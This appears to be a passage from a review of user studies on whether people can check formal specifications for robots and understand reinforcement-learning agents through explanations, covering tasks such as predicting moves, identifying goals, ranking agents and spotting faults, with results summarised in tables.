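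Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants misjudged specifications that allowed a loss. They got most of these wrong, though they were usually right about valid specifications. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, because it was only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower when they were wrong. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were just as confident when wrong as when right, although participants with greater familiarity did score somewhat higher.

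Participants read specifications presented as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. They preferred the text but did no better with it, so the notation was not the main obstacle. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and most real robots would need longer ones.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid". Some had to draw three winning plans before calling a specification valid, or one losing plan before calling it invalid. For some of them, software also checked that each plan met the specification.

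| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Read it and draw plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Read it and draw plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall score was 65%. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers would score 50%. Drawing plans took much longer and made no statistically significant difference. But each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up. The 5-point gap between the first and last rows has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 16 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful gain.

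The drawings help explain the errors. When people wrongly approved an invalid specification, the plans they had drawn were more likely to meet it than when they answered correctly. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but drawing three winning plans doesn't show that every plan meeting the specification wins. One participant took a better approach by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it.

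Unlike in the earlier study, participants did not score significantly worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones, so the tendency to approve may depend on the task design. A computer could also have solved these cases, because "winning" has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down and that only people can compare with a specification, such as watching out for nearby cyclists.

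### Predicting a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, studied a trained agent instead of a specification. Their 124 participants, none with a background in AI, watched it play a simple strategy game. At 14 points they predicted which object on the map it would attack, and then saw what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The reward bars showed the agent's decomposed value estimates, one bar for each type of reward. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

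People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither, but their predictions showed no such overall advantage. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. At one of these points, a participant with no explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while one who had seen both tried to weigh several factors and chose wrongly. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy fort instead of the tank threatening a friendly city, most people in every group were wrong.

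Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so the task measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. Applying that knowledge is harder than reading an answer off a chart.

The agent also had a real flaw. While exploring during training, it had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its value estimates still included penalties for such attacks even though it no longer explored. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the flaw. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the bars made it visible, but most people who saw them still missed it.

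Additional explanations also made the task more work for participants. In a first report on the same experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Anderson and colleagues' comparison group still saw how the agent played, which is important because people can learn a lot from watching. *CausalXRL* makes a similar comparison in a prediction task with eight possible answers. One group can look back at earlier game states, while the other gets causal graphs instead. If the group with graphs predicts more accurately, the graphs would be more useful than a replay.

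Most of these studies use agents that have finished training. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) instead shows people videos of agents at different stages of training and asks what they infer about how the agents learn.

### Identifying an agent's goal

People can predict a single action without knowing the agent's goal, so Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify the goal itself. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online saw a game position with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation.

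| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right little more than half as often with the description as with the video. In the 48 cases where they felt very confident after reading the description, they were right 21% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

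People shown the reward forecast did better than guessing, mainly because one agent was easier to identify than the others. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards, and people recognised it half of the time. For the other three goals, they were right about 30% of the time on average.

The two explanations that showed something about the future scored highest, as expected for a question about a long-term goal. Even with the best one, people were wrong almost half of the time. Some participants found the instructions confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, so more careful participants might have scored higher.

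### Finding faults and ranking agents

Explanations can help a great deal when they directly address the question people are trying to answer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the explanations came from a world model, a learned model of how the environment behaves. Researchers changed an agent's environment in ways that caused the agent problems, and participants had to identify the cause by combining objects and verbs from lists.

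| Change to the environment | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |

These are large, statistically significant gains on a question with a known answer. In the first row, though, most people still answered incorrectly even when the explanation helped. Participants who got explanations were also more satisfied, so satisfaction ratings and performance sometimes rise together.

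Someone choosing a system to buy or deploy has to compare several. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a larger version of noughts and crosses, then made five weaker copies by adding random noise to its neural network. Ten people watched the six agents play each other, saw charts of how each agent scored its possible moves, and ranked the agents from best to worst.

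Two participants ranked all six agents correctly, which a random ranking has a 1 in 720 chance of doing. On average, participants placed 2.9 agents correctly, compared with one for a random ranking. Seven participants correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but only three correctly placed the third-best and three the fourth-best.

The two middle agents were almost equal when they played each other, with 526 wins to 474. But against the fifth-best agent, one won 91% of its games and the other 59%. A person who chose to watch the matches against the fifth-best agent would have had a much better chance of telling the two apart. Dodge and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results don't show how much the charts added to watching the games.

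### Telling a bad decision from a good one that looks bad

The researchers in these studies knew which agent was best or what had gone wrong, but developers often don't. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), Wu, Yan and colleagues interviewed ten people who regularly use explanation tools for reinforcement learning. The interviewees look for faults by picking out decisions that seem irrational. But one pointed out that a strange decision may be a mistake or may be correct for reasons too sophisticated for the developer to see. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, looked strange but was correct.

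Another interviewee suggested checking whether each decision has persuasive reasoning behind it. This works only if good decisions come with more persuasive explanations than bad ones, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A third interviewee used a decision tree to imitate and explain an agent. The tree gave useless explanations for simple actions (e.g. a unit attacked because it saw an enemy) and obviously incorrect ones for sophisticated actions, which developers most needed explained.

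Explanations were more useful when developers already knew something was wrong. In one project, a self-driving car kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. Its explanations suggested that it was treating a roundabout as an ordinary junction and looking for traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

Wu and colleagues then built their own tool, which explains an action in words and lets users edit what the agent observed to see whether the action changes. In a study with seven developers and seven end users, developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations than with a comparison tool. Teams of people and agents also performed 25.1% better on a driving task and 16.9% better on a strategy game. These results on objective measures are encouraging, but they come from very few people.

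With a simulator, a developer can judge a strange decision by its results. She can check whether the delivery robot was right to go to the charger by running both options many times from the same state. In 100 runs, charging would return about 4.05 on average, with a standard error of 0.4, compared with 2 for delivering at once. She would then know that charging was the better choice, but not why the robot chose it.

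### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI system advises a person, an explanation improves the person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them check whether the advice is correct. In the paper's main example, an AI system says that a maze has a way through and highlights the path. A person can follow the path and see whether it hits a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. By contrast, a list of the features that influenced a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

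Fok and Weld support the claim with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a study of sepsis treatment, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when given only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The results fit the claim closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

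To check an action in a sequence of decisions, a person has to check its consequences. This can be easy when the consequences don't depend on chance. For example, a person could trace a Sokoban agent's planned route on the board and confirm that every box reaches a target. The delivery robot's outcomes do depend on chance, so the explanation "it will charge and then deliver a full load" is correct in only half of the runs. To check the robot's choice, a person would also need to know how often the charger is free and what each outcome is worth.

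Some answers are also easier to check than their opposites. A person can confirm that a capture-the-flag specification is invalid by following one losing plan step by step, but no single plan proves that a specification is valid. Similarly, a highlighted path can confirm that there is a way through the maze, but not that there is none. So if Fok and Weld are right, people should catch many more invalid specifications when software finds a losing plan and shows it to them.

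Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice, and exclude debugging and auditing. They consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions, since a person can check a path through a maze without knowing how the system found it. But a developer looking for the cause of a fault does need a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one would send her to the wrong part of the system.

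### Whether training and better presentation help

Siu and colleagues' results give limited support to one defense of explanation tools, which is that these studies mostly tested beginners, in a single session, with unpolished tools. Changing the format of a specification made no measurable difference, and familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with accuracy (0.28). But few courses teach people to check specifications by hand, so even the experts had probably practiced it little.

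Longer training might help more. Hurley and colleagues cite an analysis of 225 studies in which active learning, where students work through problems instead of only listening, improved results in science and engineering courses. Most of the strong evidence comes from courses that last a semester or longer, whereas participants in the study by Hurley and colleagues had one session. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed a study of students and researchers who already knew a similar logic. They scored higher, but their task was easier because they checked only one plan at a time and had two possible answers. They still found it harder to recognise a plan that broke a specification than one that met it.

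The evidence is better for giving people a procedure to follow. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on after-action review, a US Army method in which people work through set questions about what happened, why, and what to change. Participants who used it alongside explanations found more faults in an AI system, and raised fewer false alarms, than participants who had only the explanations.

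Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for edge cases, in which a plan meets the specification but defeats its purpose. They would like to test lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who already look for such cases in their work. They also propose software that generates plans that barely meet a specification and shows them to the person checking the specification. They have not yet tested either idea.
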